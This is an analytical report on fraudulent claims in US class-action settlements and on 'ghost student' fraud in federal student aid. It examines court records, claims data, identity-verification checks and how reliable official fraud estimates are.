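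Fatima and colleagues excluded everyone who dropped out partway, and they suspect that people uncomfortable with the technology were more likely to drop out. They didn't report how many fraudsters each product would catch, so Hedgehog may have been strict or broken. Their results also don't show which step rejected the most people or whether cheaper phones did worse. GSA listed both as questions for later analysis. The answers would help an administrator, because a confusing camera screen is easier to fix than a biased algorithm.

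People rejected in a trial might still pass in real life, by trying again in better light or reaching a human being. NIST recommends that services provide "trusted referees", trained staff who can make a judgement when the normal process doesn't fit, but doesn't require them in every case. Its list of people who may need one includes those who have no suitable documents, disabled and older people, homeless people, anyone without a bank account or much credit history, people with limited access to devices or the internet, disaster victims, children, and victims of identity theft, whom a fraud check may reject because of what the thief did.

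Applicants need a working smartphone with a decent camera for the selfie, a current photo ID for the document check, and existing records in their name for the records check. Participants in GSA's trial needed a phone and an ID to take part, so its error rates don't include people who lack either.

Sending a code by post removes the need for a smartphone and a selfie, but claimants still need documents. Posted paper cheques used to provide a similar safeguard unintentionally. NIST judges that the delay and the need for a validated address deter large-scale attacks reasonably well, but notes that relatives can intercept the letter. The code stays valid for up to 21 days within the contiguous United States, which is a long wait in a system that has to pay quickly but a minor one in a settlement that takes months to pay.

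## Court records on settlement claims

The administrators in the settlements described here looked for patterns across claims, such as a shared address or payment account, rather than relying on face matching. They refused the most suspicious claims and reported the totals to the judge. Those reports are the best public evidence on false claims in settlements, because they cover whole cases and the administrator often swears to them. But the totals count flagged claims. A refusal normally ends the matter, so nobody establishes whether the claim was false.

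### Scripts before chatbots

In 2017 the administrator KCC was handling claims in *Opperman v. Kong Technologies*, a settlement over iPhone apps that divided a fund equally among valid claims. Class members had received an emailed notice with a unique claim number, but KCC also received 46,682 claims without one. In their *Unopposed Administrative Motion for Direction Regarding Potentially Fraudulent Claims* (2017), Von Loewenfeldt, Wagstaffe and other lawyers for the class told the court that KCC suspected fraud in 5,924 of the claims without a number (13%) and in none of the claims with one.

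One internet address sent 5,419 of the suspect claims. They used only six street addresses, with small variations, and 976 gave apartment numbers, as high as 988, at what was really a single-family house in Toledo, Ohio. The other 505 came from 11 internet addresses. Some claimants had names such as "NTXMK CHARLES", and nearly all claimed for the maximum number of apps. Without the one large filer, only 1.2% of the claims without a number would have looked suspicious, so a single person with a script could make a settlement look overrun with fraud.

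The lawyers told the judge that KCC could either deny the suspect claims or email each claimant and allow a week to send a copy of a government identity card, with a utility bill if the card showed an old address. In 2017 the second option would have forced the Toledo filer to forge hundreds of documents by hand. Today software could produce them for very little money, though the forger would still need believable names and a mailbox for every claimant.

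Jones Day reports that 47% of all claims in the settlement with the chocolate maker Godiva came from a bot operating in a foreign country, citing a status report that the plaintiffs filed on 16 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two weeks earlier, so generative AI is very unlikely to have been responsible. Reuters had reported on bots filing false settlement claims as early as 2018.

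### The surge of 2023 and 2024

Three much larger cases followed, and Reuters described them in a May 2024 article carried by Claims Journal. In the Artsana and Grande Cosmetics cases, the companies' own figures for seats sold or customers affected limit how many claims could have been honest.

| Settlement | Claims filed | Finding | Who judged the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opperman (2017) | 46,682 without a claim number | 13% suspect | KCC |
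| Godiva (2022) | Not reported | 47% from a bot | Reported to the court by the plaintiffs |
| Artsana (2023) | Over 3.3 million | At least 73% impossible, given the seats sold | Nobody had finished sorting them by May 2024 |
| Grande Cosmetics (2024) | 6.5 million | 98% not valid | ClaimScore and Angeion |
| Juul (2024) | 14 million | About 80% likely fraudulent | Epiq |

Artsana, which makes children's car seats, knew it had sold roughly 875,000 of the seats in question. Even if every buyer had claimed once for each seat, about 2.4 million of the claims could not have been valid. If buyers had claimed at the 9% median rate that FTC staff found in older settlements, about 79,000 claims would have been honest and almost 98% false. Comparing claims with sales gives stronger evidence than a fraud score, because it doesn't depend on anyone's screening rules. Artsana asked the court not to approve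 its own settlement, and the judge put the deal on hold until the lawyers had dealt with the fraud. Nobody had received any money by May 2024.

Grande Cosmetics settled a class action over an eyelash serum for a little over $6 million. The settlement drew 6.5 million claims, but the company estimated that 1 million customers were affected, so at least 5.5 million claims were false or duplicates. Angeion and the screening company ClaimScore accepted just over 110,000. Before any deductions, an equal split would come to less than a dollar per claim filed, or about $55 per claim accepted. The class's lawyers told the judge that the accepted claims amounted to a significant share of the 1 million customers. That share, about 11%, is close to the usual claims rate, which is reassuring but doesn't show that these were the right 110,000 people. Don Beshada, whose company makes and sells ClaimScore,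 is also a plaintiffs' lawyer.

In the Juul case, Epiq told a federal court in California that about 80% of 14 million claims were likely fraudulent. Valid claims were to share a $45.5 million fund from the tobacco company Altria. Before fees, each claim would have been worth about $3.25 if all 14 million were valid, or about $16 if 2.8 million were. Having to share the money with millions of others evidently didn't deter fraudsters.

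The percentages for the three later cases are far higher than for the first two, but they aren't evidence of a trend in settlements generally, because reporters and defence lawyers picked out these cases after fraudsters had attacked them. Beshada knew of at least eight settlements hit by similar waves since 2023, a small share of the cases that administrators handle.

### Who counted 80 million

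The count of 80 million suspect claims in 2023 comes from Digital Disbursements, a payment processor owned by Western Alliance Bank. It processes payments for many administrators, so it could count across cases. But according to Jones Day, its caseload grew from 80 cases in 2021 to 323 in 2023, which would have quadrupled the number of suspect claims if nothing else had changed.

Dividing by the number of cases removes that effect. Suspect claims per case rose 47-fold, from about 5,300 in 2021 to about 248,000 in 2023. But the average may not describe a typical case. The Artsana, Grande and Juul settlements together had about 20 million claims that were impossible, refused or likely fraudulent. It isn't clear how many of those were among the 80 million, but about a dozen settlements of similar size could account for the whole total.

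Digital Disbursements used dozens of fraud indicators, including a payment account shared by several claims. Another was an email domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) less than three years old, if the claim also had at least one other indicator. New domains matter because their owners can create unlimited addresses on them. Jones Day calculated from another figure in the count that Digital Disbursements received about 135 million claims in 2023, so about 59% were suspect. Honest households that share an account can hardly explain most of the suspect claims.

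### Evenflo's listed buyers and everyone else

The Evenflo settlement offered two ways to claim, which allows a comparison within one case. Parents alleged that Evenflo had misled them about the safety of its "Big Kid" booster seats, and the company agreed to pay $3.5 million in cash. The class covered purchases from 2008 to 2022, so some buyers had to remember a purchase from 17 years earlier. Epiq, the administrator, had contact details only for people who had registered a seat or bought one on Evenflo's website. It sent them a notice with a unique ID that let them claim with one click. Everyone else could fill in a form, and ClaimDepot's *Evenflo Big Kid Booster Seat $3.5M Class Action Settlement* told them to supply purchase details or documentation.

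The figures come from Epiq's declarations to the court. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Final Approval* (2026) cites a supplemental declaration by Cameron Azari for the total of 733,298 claims. *Evenflo Settlement Payments* (Levine, 2026), an article on a website that publicises settlements, attributes its breakdown as of 24 February 2026 to a supplemental declaration. The breakdown is second-hand, but its parts add up to the memorandum's total.

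| How the claim arrived | Claims | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the notice records | 34,731 | 34,731 | 100% |
| Paper form, no notice sent | 622 | 622 | 100% |
| Web form, no notice sent | 697,945 | 40,432 | 5.8% |
| Total | 733,298 | 75,785 | 10.3% |

Epiq delivered 957,858 notices to people on its list, and about 3.6% of them claimed. This is close to the 4% average that FTC staff found when they weighted older cases by size, and it suggests that the matched claims came mostly from real customers. The open web form received 20 times as many claims. Evenflo had sold millions of seats, so there were certainly unlisted buyers, but they had seen only advertisements and news and had to fill in a longer form. They are very unlikely to have claimed at a far higher rate than people on the list, who could claim with one click.

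The two acceptance rates are hard to compare because Epiq used different rules for each group. It accepted the first group because the claims matched the records and screened the second for fraud indicators, so the 100% rate doesn't show how many matched claims were false. According to the memorandum, people who used the unique ID filed 31,823 claims, about 2,900 fewer than the total matched. The rest presumably matched the records in some other way, perhaps by name and address, which a thief with a leaked customer list could also do. It would be harder for the thief to use an ID that Epiq had sent to the customer.

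The number of accepted claims also changed over time. On 2 February the class's lawyers told the judge that approximately 239,606 claims were "submitted and verified", though Epiq was still analysing a large number for fraud. Three weeks later 75,785 accepted claims remained. Either the lawyers had used "verified" for claims that had passed only a first check, or Epiq had tightened its screening. With $2.5 million to share, the lower of Levine's two assumptions, each accepted claim would receive about $10 on the first count and $33 on the second. If Epiq had accepted every claim, each would have received $3.40.

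Evenflo had its own reason to want false claims rejected. Each accepted claim also earned a $25 credit towards Evenflo products for each seat, up to two seats, with no cap on the total number of credits. Accepting all 733,298 claims would have created at least $18 million in credits, five times the cash fund, although few fraudsters would have had much use for them.

### How many refusals were honest

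Epiq denied 657,513 open web claims, most of which must have been false. But if only 5% were genuine, it turned away about 33,000 real customers, almost as many as the 34,731 it paid based on its own records.

One way to estimate the number is to start with the buyers. Suppose 2 million people bought a seat but weren't on Epiq's list. If they claimed at the same 3.6% rate as people on the list, they would have made about 72,000 honest claims. Epiq accepted only 41,000 claims from this group, so it would have refused at least 31,000 honest people. If only 1% claimed, they would have made 20,000 honest claims. Epiq might then have refused no honest people, but at least half of the open claims it accepted would have been false. The 1% rate seems more realistic for people who saw an advertisement for a lawsuit about an old car seat.

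According to Levine, the web claims that Epiq accepted had fewer than three fraud indicators, so a false claim with two would have passed. For even half of the 40,432 accepted web claims to be honest, the screen must have stopped about 97% of the false ones. If it stopped 95%, the great majority of the accepted web claims were false. Epiq may therefore have paid many fraudsters, as well as refused many honest buyers, without the court record showing it.

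Counting fraud indicators works poorly when one innocent fact triggers several of them. Lewis describes apps that help people find settlements and file for them. To an administrator, these claims look like many standard forms from a few devices or internet addresses, but many come from people who qualify. An Evenflo buyer who used such an app could have triggered a few indicators without doing anything wrong. Levine lists signs that administrators commonly use, including shared internet addresses, temporary email addresses and implausible households, but doesn't identify the ones Epiq counted.

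The lawyers told the judge that the class had made eight requests to leave and no objections. These figures can't be evidence that people accepted the refusals, because the deadline for objecting was 10 October 2025, more than six weeks before the deadline for claims, and no claims had been refused by then. The judge approved the settlement on 25 February 2026, according to Hagens Berman, one of the law firms for the class. The count of valid claims was then one day old. Buyers whose claims Epiq refused are bound by the settlement, although it doesn't cover personal injury.

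A court could get a better answer quite cheaply by ordering the administrator to pick 500 refused claims at random and look into each one properly, for example by telephoning the claimant and asking for details of the seat. If 25 turned out to be honest, the administrator would probably have refused between 20,000 and 45,000 honest people. The same test on accepted claims would show how many false ones got through.

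### GameSpot: 401,930 forms and a redacted report

In the GameSpot case, the public can't make even these rough estimates. According to court filings, there were 401,930 claim forms for a $1.2 million fund. If every form were valid, each claimant would get less than $2 after the lawyers took their maximum share. If the administrator accepted one in ten, as Epiq did, each accepted claimant would get just under $20. Which figure is closer depends on the administrator's findings about fraud, which are redacted in the public filings.

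The filings also mention 49 phone calls, about one for every 8,200 forms. Real claimants usually have questions, so having so few calls is consistent with a lot of automated filing. It's weak evidence, though, because people who visit a video game site may dislike phoning, and the Evenflo papers include no equivalent count.

Administrators have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret. Anyone who reads that Epiq accepted web claims with fewer than three fraud indicators knows that a false claim can show two and still be accepted. But fraudsters can learn almost nothing about those methods from the number of claims an administrator refused, and honest claimants need that number to judge whether their share is fair. Epiq's total and cut-off were both public, while in the GameSpot case both are hidden. It would make more sense to publish the total and seal the cut-off than to publish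 or hide both.

### Bots, stolen identities and AI

None of the public figures above come with evidence that a claimant used generative AI. The signs of fraud in Opperman were repeated addresses and random names, and in Godiva the sign was a foreign bot. In a settlement with the drinks company Celsius, the administrator judged 49% of claims fraudulent, and many claims came from one internet address or used the same payment account. Artsana's lawyers blamed criminals with "sophisticated methods", and the Evenflo lawyers pointed to the growth of fraud in similar settlements. Neither description mentions AI. Jones Day used the heading "From AI Bots to Click-Farms", but the text beneath it gives no example of AI.

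AI may still have played a part. Someone could use it to write a filing script or invent thousands of plausible households without leaving an obvious trace on a claim form. Many of these settlements also required no documents, so there were no generated receipts to find. Evidence of AI use would have to come from elsewhere, such as a fraudster's computer, a batch of uploaded receipts with marks from the same generator, or a confession.

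Still, the pattern fits older explanations better. Lawyers and administrators told Reuters that fraud is generally more common in cases with small payouts that may not require proof of purchase. If easily made fake documents were the main cause, fraud should have grown most in settlements that do ask for documents. Claims also kept reusing the same payment accounts, as one would expect if accounts remained scarce. Epiq received the Evenflo claims in the second half of 2025, when AI tools were far better than in 2023, and 94% of the open web claims still had enough fraud indicators to be refused. More careful fraudulent claims might be among the 40,432 that passed, but most of the filing was evidently crude.

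Reuters also reported that false claims increasingly came from groups of people using stolen identities and addresses instead of bots, according to experts, who said the groups collected the money by cheque or digital payment. Some administrators suspected that these groups hid their location behind masked or stolen internet addresses. Nobody put a number on the shift, and an administrator can't easily tell whether a person or a program filled in a web form. But the shift makes sense as a response to screening. Claims filed under 976 real names at different real addresses are harder to spot than 976 claims that a script files from one house, and paying people to type them in is one way to avoid looking like a bot.

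Many bulk filers have genuine clients, so some of the volume isn't fraud. The large law firms that Lewis describes file for pension funds and companies with real losses and good records. Consumer apps typically take a small fee or a share of the payout, and often accept the user's word about eligibility. Businesses that buy people's rights to claim are more contentious. In *Stark v. Patreon* (2024), the court threw out a large batch of one such firm's assignments and requests to leave the class.

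An app user who misremembers which brand of shampoo they bought can file an invalid claim without lying. Administrators generally count these claims together with fraudulent ones. Lewis warns that apps can also file claims before the court's notice reaches anyone, so an early rush of claims is not necessarily an attack. He expects AI tools to increase bulk filing, though his employer sells services to manage it.

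The people who count false claims have other interests. Weisbrot told Reuters that a flood of claims can bring administrators more money in the short run, because they charge more to review more claims. Defence lawyers have a reason to portray class actions as broken. Plaintiffs' lawyers want high claims rates, though several also told Reuters that overly strict screening could make things harder for real claimants. The limits set by sales figures in the Artsana and Grande cases are useful because none of these people could have influenced them much.

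### How lawyers and courts have responded

Lawyers' early advice was mostly to ask for more documentation. Foley & Lardner's *A Trap for the Unwary* (2024) suggests that settling parties might require proof of purchase, or at least a declaration under penalty of perjury. Both would have stopped some of the crude filings in the cases above. They seem less useful against someone who can generate a fake receipt for a few cents and doesn't intend to be found.

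Jones Day advises companies to agree to a fixed settlement total, which protects them at honest claimants' expense. It also advises them to consider making the administrator share the cost of processing false claims. The administrator would then try harder to block bots at the start, but it would earn more by classifying a doubtful claim as genuine than as false.

#### Claim numbers and the post

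The court in the telescopes antitrust case, which concerned an alleged price-fixing conspiracy and had a $32 million settlement fund, accepted a stronger restriction. Class members with a claim number could file online, while anyone without one had to print a form and post it. Two people objected to the paper requirement, and Judge Davila overruled them in April 2025, according to a digest of rulings by the settlement administrator Kroll (2025). He found that printing and posting a form did not prejudice anybody. The administrator had also changed the website to send people to a free telephone line where they could ask for a claim number, which the court considered a necessary step against fraud.

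The Opperman figures support the judge's reasoning, since KCC found nothing suspicious among claims with numbers. The Evenflo figures also support it. People without a notice could claim on paper or online, and only 622 chose paper, while 697,945 claimed online. Fraudsters who file in bulk have little reason to mail claims when they can file online. If printing and postage cost $1.50 a claim, the cost per attempt in the earlier $30 example would rise from $2.10 to $3.60, and the break-even pass rate from 7% to 12%.

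A paper requirement also discourages honest people, who don't like buying stamps and in many cases don't own a printer. The digest gives no estimate of how many telescope buyers gave up. A short trip to the post office is probably worth it for a share of a telescope settlement, but clearly not for GameSpot's $2. A paper requirement there would have nearly eliminated claims from people without a number.

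#### Judge Lin's standing order

Judge Rita Lin's standing order of 7 May 2026, published by the Northern District of California, goes further than a ruling on one settlement because it applies to every class settlement that comes before her. She issued it 12 days before the GameSpot approval. Besides the fraud plan and the justification for any claim form, it requires the administrator to disclose:

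- whether it or its vendors will use AI to run the settlement, and what safeguards will ensure accuracy and prevent bias
- any money it will receive beyond its stated fee, including from payment companies
- any earlier settlement in which it resigned or the parties removed it, and why
- what it spent per valid claim in its five most recent settlements, where those figures are available

The AI requirement addresses the administrator's own software, which could wrongly reject many honest claims. The order doesn't mention claimants' use of AI. The fraud plan must also cover real-time fraud reporting, and the administrator may file parts of the plan under seal.

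Judge Lin will typically hold back all of the administrator's fee and 10% of the lawyers' fees until they have paid the class and filed a final account. The account must describe any fraud, any significant or recurring complaints from class members, and how the administrator or lawyers resolved them. The court can also reduce the fees or take money back if serious problems emerge later. These conditions change the incentives Weisbrot described. An administrator might still earn more from a large number of claims, but it would have to pay its staff to review them, then explain the results, before collecting anything.

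The spending figure may be less useful. If an administrator spent the same amount in the Evenflo case whichever claims it accepted, its cost per valid claim would have been about three times as high with 75,785 valid claims as with 239,606. An administrator that wants to look efficient in its next case therefore has a reason to be lenient, and one that diligently refuses false claims will look expensive. A judge would need to see the number of refused claims alongside the cost to tell diligence from waste.

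Where the parties advertised online, they must also report how many people saw the advertisements, visited the website, began a claim form and completed one. The gap between forms begun and forms completed could indicate how many honest people a check deters, although bots abandon forms too. The order doesn't expressly require the administrator to count refused claims, or to test a sample of them to see how many were wrongly refused.

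## Student aid before and after identity screening

US federal student aid pays thousands of dollars per person, while a settlement usually pays tens of dollars. The government tightened its identity checks for student aid three times between June 2025 and April 2026, so a rough before-and-after comparison is possible. The checks target "ghost students", which are stolen or synthetic identities that fraudsters enrol at colleges to collect the aid. *What Is FAFSA Fraud* (Alonso, 2026) traces the scheme back at least a decade.

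### From a stolen name to a refund

Blake (2026) describes the usual steps in *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam*. The fraudster obtains a real person's name, birth date, address and Social Security number, sometimes by buying them on the dark web. The fraudster uses these details to open a federal student aid account, enrol at a college and submit the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), the form that determines how much aid a student can get. The government pays the college, which deducts tuition and fees and refunds the rest to the "student". Community colleges make good targets because their low fees leave a larger refund and most of them accept nearly everyone who applies.

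In the simplest version of the fraud, the student collects the aid and disappears. KQED's *California community colleges losing millions to financial aid scams* describes "Pell runners" who did this with up to $7,400 from a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for students from poorer families. Colleges drop students who never take part, so some ghost students now hand in homework, according to an interview broadcast by PBA. Others complete a term of courses and steal the aid in the next one, according to Local News Matters' *Community colleges use AI to fight fraudsters* (2026).

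*How “Sharp Boys” in Nairobi Exploited America’s Student Loan System* (Olage, 2026) describes how Kenyan groups took a first payment of about $1,000, then paid academic writers small fees to attend the online classes and do the assignments. An account that got past its first semester could qualify for loans of up to $10,000.

The groups also needed people in the United States to receive the money. According to ABC News' *'It's appalling'* (2026), prosecutors allege that Francis Mogambi, a nursing assistant in Nebraska, collected cheques from colleges and sent as much as 70% of the proceeds to two brothers in Kenya. Mogambi has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is right, receiving the money cost the brothers at least 30% of it, which fits the idea that payment accounts stay expensive while fabricating claims gets cheaper. Recruiting people was also risky, as Mogambi's roommate went to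 the authorities after Mogambi allegedly tried to bring him into the scheme.

| Stage | What the fraudster does | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Submits college and aid forms | Software completes a form in seconds, against 20 to 30 minutes for a person |
| Identity check | Shows a card and a face, in person or on video | Staff at one college district suspect it |
| Coursework | Attends online and hands in work | Legislators worry about it, but the most detailed account involves paid human writers |
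| Refund | Receives the money and passes it on | None |

Generative AI most clearly saves fraudsters work on forms, although ordinary scripts could account for that saving. The evidence of its use at identity checks comes from one odd video call. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) reports that a suspected fraudster in San Diego held up a valid-looking card that matched the face on the screen. Staff noticed that the person's internet address was in Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next. The dean, Victor DeVore, says AI and software that disguises a user's location have made fraud harder to detect, but nobody seems to have established whether that face or card was fake.

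One would expect generative AI to matter most in coursework, since it can do the work the Kenyan writers charged for. In the California State Senate's *Audit Request* (2025), two senators wrote that teachers were having to decide whether to drop students whose work made no sense. Either a chatbot or a hurried person managing 20 fake students could have written that work.

### California's false applications

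The Chancellor's Office of the California Community Colleges, which oversees 116 colleges, has estimated the share of fraudulent applicants several times. CalMatters reported these estimates, and the last column here is calculated from them.

| When | Share of applicants suspected | False applications per 100 honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 20% | 25 |
| January 2024 | about 25% | 33 |
| Spring 2025 | 34% | 52 |

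If the estimates are right, false applications therefore roughly doubled relative to honest ones. But the estimates count suspected fraud, so some of the increase may reflect the office's improving ability to spot suspicious applications. The legislature gave the office $150 million for cybersecurity in 2022, and the office bought subscriptions to several authentication services, according to the senators.

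Generative AI can't explain the level of fraud in 2021, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. CalMatters links the early fraud to classes moving online in the pandemic. KQED adds that the federal government had made it easier for students to prove they were eligible and was offering one-time grants. AI could have contributed to the later rise, but so could fraudsters learning from each other that the scheme worked.

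Congressman Kevin Kiley, quoted by the Econ Standard, said that 1.2 million applications in 2024 were false, over a third of the total. Blake gives 31.4% for the same year. Some colleges saw much higher shares. The Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected that 64% of the applications it received from January to March 2025 were false, even though they had already passed the state's filter.

### How few ghost students get paid

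Colleges reported losing more than $11 million to aid fraud in 2024, according to LAist (2025). That is an average of about $9 for each of 1.2 million false applications.

One defendant in New Jersey allegedly received more than $1 million linked to more than 300 fraudulent student accounts, or roughly $3,300 per account, according to *DOJ Makes Arrests in FAFSA 'Ghost Student' Scheme* (Knott, 2026). At that average, California's colleges would have paid roughly 3,300 ghost students in 2024, or one for every 360 false applications.

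A pass rate of 0.3% would lose money in a $30 settlement, but it can be profitable in student aid. Suppose each application costs $2.10, as in the earlier example. Filing 1.2 million of them would cost about $2.5 million and bring in $11 million. That leaves about $2,500 per successful ghost student to pay for coursework and for people like Mogambi.

Colleges can only report fraud they discover. A ghost student who completes a few courses and then stops repaying a loan looks like any other borrower in default, at least until the person whose name was used finds out. Heather Brady of San Francisco learned from a police officer at her door that someone had applied to Arizona community colleges in her name. She then found a loan of over $9,000 for courses at a California college, Fortune (2025) reports.

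The known losses are small compared with total aid. Even in the worst months, they came to less than 1% of aid to California's community college students, according to CalMatters. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) said it had found nearly $90 million in fraudulent federal aid payments nationwide, including more than $30 million to dead people and more than $40 million to companies using bots as fake students. The Department pays out over $100 billion a year (Barth, 2026, *Department of Education Targets Ghost Students Plaguing California Colleges*), so $90 million would be less than 0.1% of that even if it had all gone in one year. Officials have told ABC News that the scam costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but $300 million would still be only 0.3%.

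Some colleges lose much more than these averages imply. The College of Southern Nevada wrote off $7.4 million in a single semester, according to Olage. Colleges bear the loss themselves because, as Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) explains, they must return aid paid to an ineligible student even if they had no warning. Ghost students also take seats in full classes, a harm to real students that aid figures don't include.

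The national count of suspected false accounts is already being reported as a count of proven ones. In October 2026 the Justice Department said investigators had identified more than 830,000 potentially fraudulent student aid IDs, connected to $130 million in aid. In November, ABC News, citing an FBI official, reported that 830,000 fraudulent accounts had stolen more than $130 million. That averages $157 per account. If each paid account received $3,300, 39,000 accounts could have taken all the money, and about 95% of the 830,000 would have received nothing.

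### Three rounds of identity checks

The Education Department says the previous administration required fewer than 1% of students to verify their identity after submitting the aid form. In June 2025 the Department told colleges to check the identification of certain first-time applicants, in person or on a live video call, before paying them aid. Within a week it had also sent colleges almost 150,000 suspect identities from forms already in its files.

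In autumn 2025 the Department began using a vendor to identify applications that were very likely to be fraudulent, and colleges had to verify those applicants, according to CC Daily's *ED’s plan to weed out fake student aid applications* (2026). Officials expected to flag about 300,000 applications for that semester, Diya TV reports.

The third round was due the same autumn but started on 26 April 2026. Software from a financial services firm now checks every applicant for identity fraud as they finish their part of the form. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes four risk levels.

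| Risk level | What the applicant must do | What the college receives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing more | A normal record |
| Moderate | Nothing more | A normal record with a warning, and the college may check identity |
| High | Show a government identity card and take a live picture on a phone or tablet | A normal record if this succeeds, a rejected one if it fails or the applicant doesn't finish |
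| Highest | Nothing, because the form offers no chance to prove identity | A rejected record |

A college can overturn a rejection by confirming the student's identity itself. If the screening breaks down, the form goes through with a note to the college, so a technical fault blocks neither honest nor fraudulent applicants. The Department also ran the software on every form submitted earlier for the 2026–27 year and selected about 300,000 for verification by colleges.

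Only the student faces the identity check, so a false parent wouldn't have to show an ID card. This gap may matter, since the Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data* (2026) had already warned colleges in February about forms with suspect parent details.

Congress may make the screening permanent. The House of Representatives passed the No Aid for Ghost Students Act by 249 votes to 172 on 10 June 2026, and Congress was still considering it at the end of November, according to Blake. The bill lapses if it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Alonso says it would essentially write the present system into law, but it seems to go further. Blake says colleges would have to verify every flagged applicant in person or on a live call before paying, whereas a high-risk applicant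 can now pass the check using a phone, without the college doing anything.

### Why California's losses fell

Fraudsters took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid from California's community colleges between January and March 2025. For spring 2026, the colleges had reported losing just under $1.5 million in federal aid and about $330,000 in state aid when CalMatters wrote in May, roughly 70% less in total. Local News Matters reported a similar total for the first quarter of 2026, about $1.9 million, including just under $700,000 in March.

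The real-time screening started on 26 April, so it can't explain a better first quarter. The June 2025 rule and the vendor's flags came early enough to have contributed. But Jory Hadsell of the Chancellor's Office said the federal policy had no impact in California, because most colleges were already asking students to show identification on a video call. The Department had publicly blamed California officials for the fraud, so neither side is a neutral judge of the policy's effect.

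Several other things changed at about the same time:

- About two-thirds of the colleges adopted software from a company called N2N, which uses AI to spot suspicious applicants. Hadsell told LAist that staff who review records one at a time miss patterns that the software finds.
- The state's application portal improved its filter.
- Around half of students were verifying their identity under a new state policy by May 2026, before it became compulsory in July.
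- Colleges around the country were using tighter controls on refunds. Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) describes some that freeze suspicious accounts or confirm attendance before releasing any money.

The share of applications that the Los Rios district suspected were fraudulent fell from 64% in early 2025 to about 12% in spring 2026. A spokesperson told CalMatters that it's hard to say which measure made the difference. The drop doesn't necessarily mean fewer attempts, because the district only sees applications that the state portal lets through. Better filtering by the portal would lower the share even if the number of attempts hadn't changed.

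Some of the decline may also be temporary. According to the senators' letter, by April 2025 colleges had reported losing a little over $3 million in federal aid and $700,000 in state aid since January. A year later, reported losses for January to March 2025 had grown to $6.5 million, partly because the first count left out late March and partly, it seems, because colleges discover fraud late. If the spring 2026 figure grew in the same proportion, it would reach about $3.2 million, still half the 2025 level. Fraudsters who now complete a term before stealing would also push some losses into later terms.

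Colleges could separate some of these explanations with data they already hold. About a third of them hadn't adopted N2N's software by May 2026, so comparing monthly losses at colleges with and without it, before and after adoption, would give an estimate of its effect. The comparison would have to leave out districts that use a rival product, such as Los Angeles.

Autumn 2026 was the first full term under real-time screening, and California doesn't seem to have published losses for it. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges*, with an estimated release date of autumn 2026, is to count fictitious students and the aid they received for each year since 2020. Federal prosecutors announced the first charges from their nationwide investigation in October, against five people accused of schemes to take a combined $2.9 million, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as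 part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026). The charges came too late to explain a fall in losses in the spring.

### A billion dollars "prevented"

The Education Department said in December 2025 that it had prevented $1 billion in aid fraud since January. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) then estimated that its efforts would save over $1 billion during the current year's aid cycle. In June, the department's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement* (2026) credited the real-time screening with more than $100 million since April. By October, Knott reports, officials put the total at more than $2 billion. It isn't clear how the total grew so much in four months, but it might combine the $1 billion reported in December with the estimate for the current aid cycle.

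None of the announcements explains the calculation, but multiplying 300,000 flagged applications by $3,300 of aid each gives about $1 billion. If the Department did something like this, the billion is an estimate of attempted fraud, plus any aid that honest people among the flagged would have received. The figure would be higher than what fraudsters would otherwise have received, because colleges were already catching most ghost students.

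The U.S. Department of Education's *Victories for American Taxpayers* (2026) puts the fraud prevented in California at more than $171 million. In the worst 12 months on record, to about April 2025, the colleges there reported losing a little over $13 million in federal and state aid combined. The Department's figure could represent money saved only if losses would have grown 13-fold without the new rule. Kiran Kodithala, N2N's chief executive, told CalMatters there was "no basis for those numbers". Kodithala estimated that N2N's software prevented over $34 million in fraud. N2N sells that software, and the estimate is still more than double the worst year's reported losses.

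In June, McMahon also said that the previous administration had allowed criminals to steal billions. In December, the Department announced its own count of wrongly paid aid, which was $90 million. Undetected fraud could make the true total much larger, but nobody has shown that it reaches billions.

### What the 0.4% leaves out

CC Daily reports that only 0.4% of the students flagged for verification since the vendor started work in autumn 2025 were legitimate students who took the extra steps to prove it. This one percentage is the main evidence that the screening rarely hurts honest people. The article's writer works for the American Association of Community Colleges, whose members had long asked for more help against fraud.

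A flagged person who didn't complete verification could be a fraudster, or an honest applicant who never saw the message, had no valid identity card, chose another college, or decided that college was too much trouble. The percentage doesn't distinguish between them. How much this matters depends on what share of honest people complete verification. The table applies the 0.4% to 300,000 flags, which gives 1,200 proved legitimate, and varies that share.

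| Share of flagged honest people who complete verification | Honest people flagged | Honest people who drop out | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2,400 | 1,200 | 0.8% |
| One in ten | 12,000 | 10,800 | 4% |
| One in fifty | 60,000 | 58,800 | 20% |

The bottom row is hard to believe. Thousands of dollars in aid is a much stronger reason to find a passport than a $10 settlement payment, and most enrolled students would surely try. The middle row is more plausible, because many people fill in the aid form and never enrol anywhere, whether or not they are flagged. Honest applicants who went elsewhere or changed plans did not necessarily lose aid, so only some of the dropouts count as false rejections. A few of the 1,200 could also be fraudsters who passed the check, which would make the honest share smaller.

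Colleges have little reason to look for real applicants who drop out after being flagged. Under the federal guidance, a college must help an enrolled or admitted student who asks to clear a flag, but needn't respond to anyone it hasn't admitted. It has to repay the money if it approves a ghost student, whereas ignoring a real applicant loses it only a possible enrolment.

The Department could settle most of this by following up 1,000 flagged people, chosen at random, who never completed verification. It would have to contact them at an address from another source, such as tax records, because the phone number and email on a false form come from the fraudster. It would ask each person whether they had applied for aid and, if so, why they stopped. People who hadn't applied would learn that someone had stolen their identity, which alone would justify the cost of the mailing. If 40 of the 1,000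 were honest applicants, the true share would probably be between 3% and 5%, or about 9,000 to 15,000 people in every 300,000. For those who didn't reply, the Department could at least check college enrolment records to see whether they were studying somewhere without aid.

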